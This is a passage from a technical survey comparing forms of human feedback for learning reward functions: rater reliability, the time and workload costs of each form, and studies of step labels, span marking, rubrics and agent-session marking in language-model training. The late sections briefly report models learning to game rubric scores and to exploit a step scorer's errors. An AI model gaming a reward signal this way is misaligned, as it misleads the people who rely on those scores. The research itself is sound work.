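There is much less evidence about whether people can say where a trajectory went right or wrong. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined recordings of 50 people watching programs learn three video games. Each person continuously scored the program between −1 and 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two searching games. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to find moments that looked alike, then plotted the scores each person had given them. In the searching games, the same person often gave near-identical moments very different scores. The pattern was weaker in bowling.

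Ji and Chen think that people's standards rise during a session. An evaluator may reward a program for exploring at first, then penalise the same behaviour once it should be heading for the target. The plots can't show how much of the variation comes from this, because late reactions and differences that the network missed would also scatter the scores.

Ji and Chen compare only scores given within five seconds of each other, before the person's standard has had time to change. Each five-second window holds ten scores, which gives 45 pairs, and the learner treats scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range as equal. With good evaluators, programs trained on these comparisons performed better than programs trained on the raw scores. The method also worked well when Ji and Chen combined the judgements of many evaluators, despite differences in the quality of feedback. Combining judgements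 suits a shared goal such as finding the treasure, but it would average out the personal taste a car is supposed to learn.

Comparing nearby scores doesn't correct for a user's delay in reacting. The recordings contain about two scores per second, so someone who reacts one second late enters each score two places too late. If a car brakes harshly for one second, the bad score is then assigned entirely to the recovery. A designer could measure the delay with a few clips in which something obvious happens at a known time, then shift that user's scores earlier by that amount.

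In segment marking, users can pause and replay the clip, so reaction time matters less, but they may still put a cut in the wrong place. The learner can allow for this by treating the cut's position as uncertain. In the earlier example, the user marked two good moves as bad along with the mistake before them, which lowered the probability the learner assigned to the true values from 0.50 to 0.15. If the learner instead treats the cut as equally likely to be correct, one step late or two steps late, and averages the three probabilities, the probability it assigns to the true values rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54.

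People also disagree with each other. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time. Those figures are for choices between whole answers, and some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste. To separate taste from error in segment marks, a designer should have the same person mark some clips twice.

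### What one wrong reason can do

A wrong reason does more harm when the learner treats reasons as reliable. Suppose a user who cares only about clearance sees the original pair in the running example, chooses A, and names speed by mistake. The table shows the learner's belief afterwards. The last column shows how many times the user would then have to name clearance on the same pair before the true weighting became the most likely again.

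| Learner's assumption about reasons | (1, 0), true | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | Correct answers to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β′ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 2 |
| β′ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 4 |
| β′ = 3.8 | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 40 |
| β′ = 3.8, with 10% of answers random | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 9 |

With β′ at 3.8, the learner assigns a probability of about 1 in 2,000 to this user making such a mistake, so when one occurs, it almost rules out the truth. Assuming that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues did for choices, limits the effect of a mistake while still letting the learner learn a lot from correct reasons. A designer who uses a high β′ should always include such an allowance.

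### Estimating reliability for each form

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that overestimating a user's reliability, β, is worse than underestimating it. If the user never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the answers as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If the user does make a mistake, the true reward function gives that answer a probability that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming a high β can therefore make the learner confident in the wrong reward function, while assuming a low β makes it take longer to settle on one.

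The researchers estimated β by giving a user a known reward function and asking for feedback that followed it. For each form of feedback in the simulations, they used four such functions with five answers each, then picked the β that made those 20 answers most likely. Metz and colleagues describe six forms, including ratings and corrections, as choices from different sets of options, so a designer can give each form its own β in one model.

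Seven people then tested the method on a grid-navigation task. They gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and made pairwise choices, which they found easy to get right. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for choices. It helped most when the program could select the form of feedback, because with β = 1 for both forms, the program selected the unreliable demonstrations too often.

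This kind of calibration may overestimate how reliable people's reasons are. People who have just been told that clearance matters most can easily name it, but that doesn't show how well they know their own motives. A designer could instead estimate β′ and the weights together from users' real answers. Because β and β′ both depend on the scale of the weights, the designer can learn only how reliable reasons are relative to choices, and so should fix β at 1.

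No value of β corrects every bias. In the simulations, a fitted β helped when users were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β also won't correct the bias of a passenger who always names clearance because it sounds responsible, so the learner needs other ways to detect it.

### Repeating questions and comparing answers

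Asking the same question twice measures random error. If a user has a 90% chance of picking their usual answer each time, the two answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The designer can therefore estimate the error rate from how often answers match, provided the repeats are far enough apart that users don't remember their first answers. Swapping the two drives' positions on the repeat also reveals users who favour one side of the screen, a position bias like that of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

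Repeating a question can't detect a false reason that the user gives every time, but the learner can also check whether the reason agrees with the choice. This check works only on pairs that trade one feature against another. If drive A is better than drive B on both clearance and speed, either reason is consistent with choosing A. If A has more clearance but is slower, someone who picks B and names clearance has contradicted themselves, unless they actually want less clearance. The interface shouldn't list only the features on which the chosen drive is better, because that would hide the contradiction. Agreement doesn't prove that a reason is true, however, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments often gave reasons that fitted the option in front of them.

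The most direct test is whether the reasons help predict choices the learner hasn't seen. The designer sets aside some plain choices, trains one reward function on the remaining choices alone and another on the same choices with reasons, and compares how well each predicts the choices set aside. With 20 held-out choices from one user, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reveal a modest gain. The designer therefore has to pool results from many users, even if each user gets a personal reward function.

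A reward model can also be damaged without losing much accuracy. Wu trained reward models for language-model answers after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but 11% of the model's preferences flipped. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs flipped 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%. That test is harsher than real life, since a user who can't tell two options apart will still be right about half the time. But it shows that a designer should also check the probabilities the model gives to held-out choices, and include situations unlike those in training.

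The designer can use the same test to set β′, by trying several values, including zero, and keeping the one that best predicts the held-out choices. The designer then confirms the gain on another set of choices. If the best value is zero, there is no point in asking those users for reasons.

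## Measuring user effort and comparing the forms fairly

A designer can use held-out choices to test whether reasons improve the reward function, but not whether they were worth the user's time. That requires measuring the user's effort and estimating what the same effort would have achieved with pairwise choices. The result depends on the unit of effort. Most of the studies so far compare methods by number of queries, which favours methods that ask long questions.

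### Learning per query, per answer and per minute

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching a program to classify words as positive or negative. The user could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. They timed real people on each type of query, then used simulated annotators, based on people's ratings of words, to count how many queries the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per query by the number of queries gives the total time.

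| Question | Seconds per query | Queries | Answers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 936 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 17.3 | 191 | 764 | 55 minutes |

In the answers column, a ranking counts as four answers, three for deciding which word comes next and one for the cut-off. Ranking needs the fewest queries and the fewest answers, but picking one word takes the least time. When the program selected questions by expected information per second, it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. The baseline is labelling single words, so these results don't show how either richer question would compare with pairwise choice.

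Counting answers compares forms of feedback fairly only if every answer takes about the same effort. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) assigns each form a number of effort units, such as four for ranking four items, and then checks the units against the seconds people took. Designers who can time users can compare those times directly instead of using units.

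### The break-even point

A richer question beats pairwise choice per minute if:

information per richer query / information per choice > time per richer query / time per choice

Suppose a choice takes 4 seconds and a richer query takes 12. In ten minutes, the user can make 150 choices or answer 50 richer queries. If each choice gives 0.2 bits, a richer query has to give more than 0.6 bits to provide more information in the same time. A richer query that gives 0.5 bits provides two and a half times as much information as a choice, but 50 of them give only about 25 bits, compared with 30 from the 150 choices.

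These totals assume that every answer is equally informative. Later answers usually add less because earlier ones have already reduced the learner's uncertainty, so a safer comparison measures how many minutes each form takes to reach the same regret.

The measured time must include watching the trajectories. If the user watches two ten-second drives one after the other and then takes 4 seconds to choose, the query takes 24 seconds. Naming the deciding feature adds perhaps 6 seconds, which makes the query 25% longer. The feature answer then has to add 25% to the information from the choice to match the choice alone in information per second. With one-second clips, the same 6 seconds would double the length of the query. Extra questions about trajectories the user has already watched are therefore more worthwhile when the trajectories are long.

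Instructions also take time. If the 12-second query needs two minutes of explanation and the choice needs none, a five-minute session has room for 15 richer queries or 75 choices, so each richer query has to be worth more than five choices. In a half-hour session, the explanation takes up a smaller share of the time, and the break-even point falls to about 3.2 choices per richer query.

### Workload and frustration

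Two questions can take the same time but differ in how tiring they are. Researchers often measure this with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire published in 1988. After a session, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how much effort they made and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, people also compare the six scales in pairs to determine how much each one counts. Many researchers now skip that step and report the plain average, known as the raw TLX. According to *Just Like This* (2026), a study of a graphics interface, the two versions correlate closely.

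Comparing scores from different studies requires care, because some researchers use a scale from 0 to 100 and others use one from 0 to 20. The performance scale runs from good to bad, so that a high number means more workload on every scale. The physical scale covers the whole body, so *Just Like This* added a separate question about tired arms and hands. A study in which people teach a robot by pushing its arm around would need a similar question.

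Some researchers use only the frustration scale, with the question "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" It can reveal problems that response times don't show, such as a question that takes little time but that users don't know how to answer.

Accounting for workload can also reverse a ranking. Suppose ten minutes of pairwise choices give 30 bits at a workload of 20 out of 100, and ten minutes of a richer form give 36 bits at a workload of 40. The richer form gives more bits per minute, but only 0.9 bits per point of workload, compared with 1.5 for choices. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a score of 40 doesn't mean the session was twice as hard as one that scored 20. A designer could instead set the highest workload users should have to accept, then pick the form that gives the most bits per minute within that limit.

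### Early timings of questions about features

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, measured how long people took to judge features when teaching a program to sort documents by topic. Eight people said whether a word or short phrase would help identify a topic, and then labelled whole documents. Judging a feature took 2.8 seconds on average, and labelling a document took 14.3. People nevertheless found features slightly harder, rating them 3.8 for ease and documents 4.2, where 5 was very easy. Those who knew little about a topic found features very hard. One person didn't recognise "ct" as a sign of a company earnings report until they saw from the documents that it meant "cents".

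The researchers then used these judgements in simulated learning sessions. The program started with two labelled documents. After each further document, it asked about up to ten features and multiplied the usual scale by ten for those the person had marked as relevant. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the program finds most of the right documents and few wrong ones. The times are estimates based on the average speeds above.

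| Topic | 7 documents (1.7 min) | 7 documents and 50 features (4.0 min) | 22 documents (5.2 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the same seven documents, the feature answers helped on every topic. But these sessions took four minutes, in which the user could have labelled about 17 documents instead. The nearest results in the paper are for 22 documents, and labelling that many did better than the feature answers on four of the five topics. On two of those four, the difference is only 0.03 and might disappear if the times were equal.

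Hurricane Mitch is the exception, probably because the word "Mitch" is a strong clue. It appeared in 42% of the documents about Hurricane Mitch and in none of those about Hurricane George. A person can point to the word immediately, while the program would need enough examples to discover it. A preference learner could gain in the same way if one feature dominates a user's choices and the available pairs seldom isolate it. For the hurricane topic, feature questions added little after the first ten rounds, so a designer could ask them early and then stop.

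Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, brought feature questions to robots. They first had 12 people learn simple tasks, such as stacking coloured shapes, from videos. The learners asked about 41 questions each, and 82% were about features, such as whether it mattered how an object was grasped. Only 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for another demonstration.

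In the second experiment, 18 people taught a robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. The robot asked two prepared questions about each skill. For cereal, it performed a movement and asked whether that was acceptable (a label question). For salt, it asked for a demonstration from a new starting position. For the drink, it asked about a feature, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

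| Question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Total | People who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 | 5 |

People answered label questions more than twice as fast as feature questions. But the robot had to perform the whole movement before asking for a label, so feature questions took slightly less time overall. Excluding the few people who needed a feature question repeated, the average answer to a feature question took 4.1 seconds.

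Thirteen of the 18 people thought the feature questions were the smartest, but the differences in how easy the questions were to answer could be due to chance. The study always paired each form of question with the same skill, so pouring a drink may have been easier to discuss than pouring cereal. The robot asked what was allowed, which is probably easier to say than what decided a preference. The time it took to ask depends on how fast this 2012 robot moved and spoke, so designers would need to time the questions on their own robot.

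### Workload of choosing, marking and demonstrating

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared pairwise choice with three other forms of feedback. It analysed answers from 144 people recruited online. Half did a task about landing a spacecraft, and half did one about captioning images. Everyone answered five questions with each of the four forms. In the landing task, the forms were choosing the better of two videos, giving one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, marking the best part of one video with a slider, and flying the spacecraft.

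Marking the best part took longer than any other form of feedback. People also rated it the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and ranked it last. These results suggest that segment marking may also be hard on users, although the two tasks differ. Users marked only one good stretch with the slider, while in ARC they divide the whole trajectory into good and bad segments.

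Pairwise choice took longer than flying the spacecraft or giving a thumbs-up, probably because people had to watch two videos. They were also less confident in their answers. In the final ranking, people put flying first and pairwise choice second. The spacecraft needed only four keys, so these results may not apply to robot arms with many joints.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load without relying on people's opinions. During each question, people pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task is taking up more attention. The reaction times did not agree with the ratings. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest while marking, even though they rated it as the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest this happened because people spent longer on the marking questions and so had more opportunities to watch the circle. Neither measure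 is therefore reliable by itself.

The study did not train anything with the answers, so marking may still have been worth the extra effort. To find out, researchers would have to compare what a learner gained from each form of feedback when users spent the same amount of time on it.

### Spoken feedback from people with paralysis

For some users, the physical effort of answering matters more than the time. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then told the researchers how fast it should move, how often it should announce its actions and how close it should come. Each person did this in three ways, in varying order.

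| Method | What the person did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Comments in their own words | Spoke or typed after watching each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise choice | Compared combinations of settings | Stopped at 30 min |

The pairwise method needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them. The comments averaged 73 words, but one participant gave only four words and another gave 226. A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping further away when approaching the user's side. Most participants agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists checked the rules for safety.

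The comments scored better than pairwise choice on all six NASA-TLX scales. Shankar and colleagues show these scores only in a chart and report no statistical test, although they call the reduction in workload significant. Compared with the questionnaire, the comments scored better on mental demand, physical demand and performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. They attribute the worse scores to one person who was exhausted from having just done the pairwise comparisons.

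The study is good evidence that people with severe motor impairments shouldn't have to compare every pair, but weaker evidence against pairwise choice in general. Few designers would ask about all 153 pairs, since a learner with a reward function can use one answer to predict many others. The pairwise session lasted about five times as long as the comments, so the difference in workload partly reflects session length. The researchers also didn't compare the robot behaviour the three methods produced, so the study can't show which method learned more per minute.

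A limited pairwise session can be much easier. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared 40 pairs of vibration patterns in just under 13 minutes and rated the workload at 3.7 out of 20 on average. This suggests that 40 comparisons are not exhausting in themselves, although vibrations are quicker to compare than videos of a robot and the study did not focus on people with paralysis.

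For the kitchen robot, the questionnaire was the stronger competing method. It took a third less time than the comments and also had a low workload. However, someone has to write new questions for every new robot or situation.

### Six forms of simulated feedback

The broadest comparison is the ten-task simulation by Metz and colleagues, in which the learner received 10,000 items of each of six forms of feedback: ratings, pairwise choices, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. Descriptions and descriptive preferences were generally among the best. The main exception was a swimming robot, which learned best from demonstrations.

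The descriptive forms had an advantage because their feedback contained information that people couldn't provide. To create descriptions, the program grouped similar states and actions from all the recordings into 10,000 clusters and gave the learner the average true reward in each. A pairwise choice gave the learner at most one bit of information, about which of two segments of up to 50 steps had the higher total reward.

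A descriptive preference also carries at most one bit, because it only identifies which of two clusters is better. But it compares two points in the space of behaviour instead of two long segments, so there is no credit assignment problem. The averages behind it are also much less noisy than the reward of a single moment. The learner did better with these forms partly because the program had already identified which states and actions were good.

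No person could look at a cluster of joint angles and motor commands and state its average reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect in practice. They also compared the forms using equal numbers of items, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 choices. At three to five seconds each, the choices alone would take 8 to 14 hours. The study shows that a neural network can learn well from many forms of feedback, but not which form a designer should ask people for.

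### Faults to look for in a comparison

Many simulated users answer with the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models of people are too simple and that researchers need more realistic ones to test their methods. Suppose a user weights clearance at 0.6 and speed at 0.4, and always names clearance because it matters more to them in general. The learner shows pairs that differ by 0.5 units on clearance and 2 on speed, and considers the three weightings from the running example with β′ = 1. After five answers, it assigns a 96% probability to the user caring only about clearance. A simulated user that follows the formula would usually name speed on these pairs, so testing with it would not reveal this error. Researchers should therefore also test the learner on simulated users that follow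 a different rule.

Some comparisons, including the tests of ARC and reward sketching, have no pairwise baseline. Others have a weak one, as when Hirota and colleagues compared language feedback with random pairs and Shankar and colleagues used every possible pair. Poorly chosen pairs can make pairwise choice more tiring as well as less informative. In *CRED* (2026), people made pairwise choices with pairs selected in three different ways. Their median workload was 1.83 with the paper's own method, and 2.33 and 2.67 with the other two.

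Small studies often miss real differences. Suppose three in four people would get better results from a richer form of feedback than from pairwise choice. If a study of ten people counts how many do better with each form, the result is statistically significant only if at least nine do better with the same one. The chance that the richer form reaches that threshold is 24%. With 30 people, the chance of a significant result in its favour rises to about 80%.

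Finally, an accurate reward function doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the trained robot performed. A simulated four-legged robot did poorly despite a close match, while a simulated humanoid with a looser match did almost as well as an expert. Tien and colleagues had found the same problem with the robot arm that rarely reached its target despite an accurate reward function. A comparison should therefore measure regret, or ask people to judge the behaviour.

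### The main studies side by side

The table covers the main comparisons of richer feedback. When a study used several measures, the table gives the one closest to what a user would notice.

| Study and form | Baseline | Held equal | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues: feature query | Pairwise choice | Queries | Simulated, and 10 people | People chose its drives 74% of the time |
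| Peng and colleagues: per-feature comparison and description | Pairwise choice | Queries | Simulated, and 36 people given preferences | More accurate reward |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues: ratings of features | Pairwise choice | Choices | 899 people | 2 to 3 points more accurate with a five-point scale |
| Holk and colleagues: reasons in words | Pairwise choice | Choices | 40 people | Reward of about 0.8 instead of 0.6 |
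| Hirota and colleagues: requested changes | Pairwise choice, random pairs | Queries | 10 people | Ratings 24% higher, with 11% less time per query |
| Cui and Niekum: segment marking (ARC) | Demonstrated actions, random trajectories | Rounds, then inputs | Simulated | Best per input |
| Patel: segment-by-segment comparison | Pairwise choice | Rounds | Simulated | Faster on one task of two |
| Koppol and colleagues: marking the best part | Pairwise choice and two others | Questions | 144 people | Slowest and most frustrating; no learning measured |
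| Shankar and colleagues: comments | Questionnaire, all possible pairs | Task shown | 10 people | Less workload than pairs; behaviour not compared |
| Raghavan and colleagues: relevant words | Document labels | Documents | 8 people's answers, simulated learning | Better per document, mixed per minute |
| Metz and colleagues: descriptions | Pairwise choice and four others | Items | Simulated | Generally best, with true rewards built in |

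None of these studies gave people equal time with each form of feedback and then compared the learned behaviour. Hirota and colleagues came closest, but they used random pairs.

A fair test would have each person use both forms in random order, with, say, 15 minutes for each, including the instructions and any replays. The learner would select the pairs by information gain in both sessions, and people would fill in the NASA-TLX after each one. They would then watch drives planned with the two learned reward functions, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they would rather ride in. With 30 people, the sessions would take about 15 hours in total, plus the time to judge the drives.

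## Detailed feedback in training language models

Two studies of language models came closer to the equal-time test that the studies of robots and driving lack. In language model training, the trajectory is a written answer, a chain of reasoning or an AI agent's session on a computer. Rating an answer's accuracy or tone, or scoring it against a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should do), corresponds to answering a feature query. Labelling steps, sentences or spans of text corresponds to marking segments of a trajectory.

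In mathematics and programming, labels usually record whether a step is correct, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. This makes them easier to check but less informative about what a particular user wants.

### Labelling each step of a solution

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in a language model's solutions to difficult mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, the labeller stopped at the first negative step. The resulting training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Researchers call this method process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which labels only the final result.

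Marking only the first mistake takes little more effort than judging the whole solution right or wrong, because a labeller without an answer key has to look for a mistake anyway. A ten-step solution has eleven possible labels (no mistake, or a first mistake at any of the ten steps), so a label can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for "right" or "wrong".

The team used the labels to train a reward model, which scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. For each of 500 test problems, the model chose the highest-scoring of many solutions, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer exam and competition questions, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained model chose a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

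However, the two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment. The large step-trained model provided the labels, and smaller models learned from identical solutions with either step or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Selecting wrong solutions that looked convincing made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. This experiment is the cleaner comparison, but it doesn't account for the mistakes human labellers make or the time they take.

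### Marking errors in a written answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers where and how an answer went wrong. The workers marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked spans with incorrect or unverifiable facts, and then noted any missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each of these three types of error and added the scores with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, much like a weighted sum of features.

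The same group of workers also chose between answers in pairs, with four answers and therefore six pairs per question. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as did judging all six pairs, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback is at nearly equal time.

On 200 test questions, people preferred the answer from the model trained on marks 61 times (30.5%) and the answer from the model trained on choices 49 times (24.5%), and the rest were ties. That difference could easily be chance. The marks had a clearer advantage on completeness, with 39 wins against 19, and they also led to fewer factual errors. But the workers who marked errors also wrote corrected answers, and the completeness model learned from those corrections, so marks alone don't explain the completeness result.

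A second experiment isolates the benefit of attaching rewards to specific sentences. The researchers trained a model to avoid toxic language, using an existing program to score toxicity. One version received a single score for the whole text, and the other received the change in score after each sentence. The sentence scores add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where in the text the model receives the reward. Average toxicity, measured on the most toxic of four texts for each prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores.

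CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. The annotators read a question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When they also highlighted the spans they liked and disliked in both answers and ticked reasons for each, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Reading takes most of the time, so marking spans adds little once somebody has read the text carefully enough to choose.

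The language model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked span at a time. Each rewrite gave a training pair in which the later version should be better. Training on these pairs produced a model with an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, of 1634 in human comparisons, while training on the choices gave 1465. A model with that lead would win about 73% of comparisons, although the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The larger number of pairs doesn't explain the gain, because the score was still 1620 when the researchers cut the number to match.

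The rewriting itself may explain part of the improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test rewrites made without human marks, so it is unclear how much the model could have improved by finding the faults itself. They also used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and today's strongest models may need less help finding faults.

### How well people agree on marks

Annotators in that study agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed on the exact spans, but nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so two people could highlight different sentences and both be right.

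Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on the exact boundaries of errors. Two workers agreed much more often on whether the same part of an answer contained an error, with 83% agreement for relevance, judged on parts of sentences, and 92% for facts, judged on whole sentences. About half of the sentence parts in the training data contained a relevance error, so workers who guessed would agree about 50% of the time, and 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66. A designer should therefore define the errors in advance and convert highlighted spans to sentence labels before training on them.

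### When finer feedback does worse

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a case where more detailed feedback made a reward model worse. People scored about 5,000 AI-generated images from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average score directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's scores for new images better, even before counting the extra work of collecting answers about the attributes.

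The difference was less visible in the images the models selected. When people compared an image selected by the direct model with one selected by a detailed model, they chose the first 25.6% of the time and the second 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time. They were unsure even more often about most individual attributes, including 98.6% of the time for "funny".

Questions about attributes also took time. The overall comparison took 53 seconds on average. The eight questions about image quality took between 13 and 56 seconds each and 186 seconds in total, about three and a half times as long.

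The attribute scores used for training came from AI models, not people, so the experiment can't show that human ratings would have been unhelpful. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues invented a rule that classified images as good or bad based on three attributes. A model trained on those three attributes beat the direct one, and adding irrelevant attributes made little difference. A model trained only on the wrong attributes did much worse.

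This is the same problem that arises when the designer leaves out a driving feature. Nayak and colleagues trained their network on ticked reasons, but it avoids the problem because it doesn't compute the reward from them.

### Step labels beyond mathematics

Step labels no longer have a general advantage over outcome labels. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used each kind of label to train models that check solutions. Some models only gave a score, and others wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, step labels beat outcome labels for the models that only gave a score. Across 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled the steps, the two kinds of label performed equally well. The most reliable model overall wrote out its reasoning and was trained only on outcome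 labels.

Lee and colleagues blame the length of the solutions and errors in the model-generated labels. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. If its errors are independent, it will accept every step in 60% of correct ten-step solutions but only 13% of correct forty-step solutions.

Long solutions also often contain a mistake that the model later corrects. A checker that stops at the first mistake misses the correction and rejects a solution whose final answer is right. Outcome labels, by contrast, reward a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

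Models now do much of the labelling because of cost. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes expert labelling as accurate but slow, expensive and hard to scale. A common replacement is to have a model continue the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. A ten-step solution then takes 80 continuations and no human time. However, the score is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.15, and a model that recovers well from mistakes will make bad steps look acceptable. *SPRM* (2026) raises the related objection that such scores don't isolate each step's contribution to the result.

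Other methods need only the final outcome. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges each step of a solution and then the whole solution, but is rewarded only for the final verdict. The step judgements should improve if the model needs them to reach the right verdict. If it can reach that verdict without them, nothing in the training makes the step judgements accurate.

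Programs can check some steps directly. The method in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests each operation against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. It needs no labels, but it catches only faults that somebody specified in advance.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatically generated step labels can still be worse than human labels or a language model's direct judgements, although keeping only the labels on which different methods agree helps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's errors without reasoning any better. For now, step labels are a good choice when people or programs can check the steps reliably, as in mathematics, but a doubtful one elsewhere.

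### Rubrics and pairwise choice

Rubrics are the closest equivalent to asking about each feature separately. Developers use them for tasks such as creative writing and advice, where no program can check the answer. According to *EvoRS* (2026), rubrics have moved from broad principles to criteria written for each question, and the judge is usually a language model.

A rubric can fail to separate good answers. Suppose it has five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria and each answer meets each criterion 90% of the time. Two answers will then get the same total about 46% of the time, even if a reader would clearly prefer one. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises scoring answers one at a time, both for this reason and because models learn to game the scores. Its judge instead compares two answers using a rubric adapted to the pair.

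*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also favours comparisons, on the grounds that absolute scores are hard to define for subjective tasks such as role-playing. Its judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, to reduce position bias. The method then rewards short winning answers more than long ones, so the reward includes a preference for brevity that comes from the designer, not the judge.

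Choosing weights for the criteria is also difficult. If all of a model's answers already meet a criterion, that criterion can't help the model improve. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a method that shifts weight towards criteria on which the answers differ. This speeds up learning, but the weights no longer show how much each criterion matters to the user.

These designs use a rubric to specify what to judge, and several still use pairwise choice to judge it. They give good reason to add criteria to comparisons, but they are weaker evidence for replacing people's choices with rubric scores, because a language model does the judging and may not agree with a given user.

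### Marking an agent's session

An agent's session on a computer can involve dozens of clicks and commands, and often the only feedback is whether the task succeeded. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the screenshots from a whole session and find the first wrong action. In a failed session, that action counts as bad and the ones before it count as good. In a successful session, every action counts as good until the agent starts doing unnecessary things.

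With this feedback, an agent's success rate on five office and professional programs rose from 11.3% to 34.5%, without any human labels during training. Agents trained separately for each program reached 32.2%, while two earlier methods that learned only from success or failure reached 21.8%. Those methods also used different training algorithms, so step labels may not explain the whole difference.

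The quality of the marker mattered a great deal. On one program, the agent rose from 13.0% to 34.8% with the specially trained marker, but fell to 11.6% when an ordinary model did the marking. Penalising the first wrong action added only another 2.9 points.

A later test makes it less clear why the marks worked. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, report that the SEAgent marker classified only 54.9% of key actions correctly on a benchmark of computer sessions. Calling every action good would have scored about 53%. The marker was better at judging whole sessions. In the test by Sun and colleagues, about 74% of the sessions it approved were real successes. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from its verdict on the whole session.

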